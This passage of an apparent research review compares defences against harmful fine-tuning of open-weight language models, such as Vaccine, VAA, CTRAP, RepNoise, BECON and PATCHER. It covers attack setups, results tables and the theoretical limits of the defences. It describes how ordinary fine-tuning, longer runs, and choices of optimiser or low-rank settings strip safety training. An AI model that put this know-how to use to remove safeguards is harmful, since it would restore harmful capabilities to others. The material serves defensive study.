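Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences on four language models with seven or eight billion weights. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations. VAA disturbs the weights and concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst. SAM-unlearning combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation. Booster limits how much one simulated step of harmful training improves the model's fit to harmful answers. The other two, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destruction methods.

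The researchers deliberately used an ordinary attack. They fine-tuned each model with low-rank adaptation on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, in three passes (3,375 updates). They ran the attack at three learning rates on every defended model (72 runs), and on the undefended models for comparison. At 21 points in each run, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to the person asking. The researchers measured general capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

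Harmfulness was higher at the end of the attacker's training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. The count of 72 is limited evidence against the defences, because a model that starts near zero can hardly become less harmful, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The defences also did little to delay the rise. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

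Four runs at the highest learning rate show how much the results varied:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception, and it held at all three learning rates. But before the attack began, the defence had already removed more than a third of Zephyr's capability, which was 0.664 without the defence. Guessing gives about 0.25 on most of these questions, so the defended model would have been of little use to attackers or ordinary users.

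With VAA on Qwen3, the model became more harmful but lost most of its measurable ability. This is roughly what a self-destruction method should achieve, although VAA was designed for a different purpose. CTRAP was designed to cause a collapse, but on Zephyr the model's capability fell by only 0.07. Clean data can prevent a collapse, and the attack used none, so the conditions favoured self-destruction.

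Each run used a single random seed, which Qi and colleagues had shown to be risky. This weakens the exceptions more than the failures, because a defence that survived one run could fail in another, and one successful attack is enough to break it. All the attacks used the same data set, BeaverTails, which also supplied material for building defences. Real defenders can't count on their data matching an attacker's so closely.

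Some of the defences were tested outside their original context. Zloczower and colleagues adapted SAM-unlearning from biology knowledge to safety training, and Yi and colleagues had designed CTRAP for companies that control the fine-tuning. The settings for four of the defences were chosen partly using the capability questions, so the capability scores for those four aren't an independent check.

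### RepNoise over a hundred passes

None of the six defences removes information from representations, as RepNoise tries to do. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, partly fill this gap. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone and measured the percentage of answers that a classifier judged harmful. BECON is their own method:

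| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 75 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

RepNoise's score under attack nearly tripled between 20 and 50 passes, and by 100 it was about the same as TAR's. If training had stopped after 20 passes, the attack would have seemed to stall.

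BECON tries to make the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, which gives the attacker small gradients, and to make its curvature very uneven, which can slow gradient descent. In a standard result for bowl-shaped losses, the squared distance to the attacker's optimum shrinks at each step at least by the factor

$$1-\frac1\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Raising $\kappa$ to 100 gives a factor of 0.99, so the attacker still gets there eventually. The attack may also be faster, since the formula gives only the slowest possible progress. Nguyen and colleagues themselves conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning and doesn't prevent it.

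BECON looks almost perfect in a much shorter test in their paper. They used NPO to make Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology, then retrained it on some of the unlearned material. After three passes, accuracy rose from 26 to 51 per cent with NPO alone but stayed at 26 per cent with BECON added. The two tests involve different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But BECON would also have looked almost perfect in the harmful fine-tuning test if that test had stopped after three passes.

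### Undoing the separation first

Some of the arguments against these defences also apply to latent separation, because nothing keeps harmful and clean outputs apart once someone else is training the model.

The measurements carry over less well. A language model that has learned to refuse usually still has the knowledge to answer, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. An image generator with displaced outputs may or may not have lost some of the knowledge itself. Training steps on such different models aren't equivalent either, though the difference in the number of steps is large. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 337 updates, so an attack with as many steps as the longest one by Pan and colleagues would have ended during this warm-up.

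Pan and colleagues also named an attack that they left to future work, in which the attacker brings the clean and harmful latents back together before the usual harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning in their retest, so they didn't test this attack, and the language-model studies by Qi, Zloczower, Nguyen and their colleagues don't examine latent separation.

The result would depend on how the defence changed the network. If the defence only added a shift to the output, closing the gap removes that shift, and harmful images should return quickly. If the knowledge itself is gone, the first stage does little to help the attacker, because two groups of latents can have the same centre even if none of them decodes to a recognisable harmful picture. The experiment would help show how latent separation works, as well as whether it withstands further training. It would need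 to be compared with ordinary harmful fine-tuning of the same total length.

Attacks aimed at a defence's own mechanism have worked against gradient ascent but had less success against minor component unlearning and SEAM. An attacker may not need one against latent separation, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless images undid much of its protection in the retest.

### Rehearsing a longer attack

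If protection fades once an attack runs longer than those the defender simulated, the obvious solution is to simulate longer attacks. This takes a lot of compute when every update of the defence needs a new simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack for many updates.

PATCHER copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps, and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

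$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term rewards answers that stay safe after the attacker's change, and the second keeps the released model safe. The whole cycle runs 15 times, with a new copy each time. That takes 4,500 simulated attack steps, whereas a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence updates would take 4.5 million. In practice, PATCHER took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

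In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of a small Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model fully answered, according to another language model, on three sets of requests:

| Requests | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
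| BeaverTails | 38.8 | 79.6 | 18.1 |
| HEx-PHI | 58.6 | 93.5 | 26.5 |

The attack lasted almost seven times as long as the rehearsal, so some protection extends beyond the training conditions. The protection was weaker on a Llama model with eight billion weights, where PATCHER's figures were 56.4, 26.0 and 55.5 per cent, compared with 90.7, 48.3 and 91.3 per cent for ordinary safety training.

PATCHER came first with every judge, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which one is used. Averaged over the three sets, its figure for the Qwen model was 30 points below that of ordinary safety training according to the main judge, but only 3 to 6 points below according to four other language models. A person who checked a sample of the answers agreed with the main judge on 74 to 81 per cent of those it had called harmful.

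The theory behind the method explains why a longer rehearsal helps, but it also shows a limit. The defender needs to know which change in the weights would make the model safer after a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, and estimates it from a rehearsal of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and a rehearsal no longer than the attack, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

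$$\eta\,\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]$$

Here $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the defender does.

Suppose $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+G$ are both 0.001. After a 300-step rehearsal, the limit is 0.3 for a 300-step attack and 3.7 for a 2,000-step one. Once it exceeds 1, the theory no longer guarantees that an update of the defence will make the attacked model safer. PATCHER succeeded against longer attacks in experiments, but its theory doesn't explain why. Rehearsals of more than 300 steps also brought diminishing returns, possibly because the simulated and real attacks used different data and diverged.

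PATCHER's protection still depended heavily on the attacker's ordinary training choices. The attacked model fully answered 4.0 per cent of harmful requests on average with one optimiser and 44.9 per cent with another. A different training loss raised the figure above 40 per cent, and one setting of low-rank adaptation raised it above 60, though the other defences did even worse with that setting. PATCHER also became weaker as the attacker's data set grew. Its main test used 200 harmful examples, while Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000, so it has not been shown to survive an attack on that scale.
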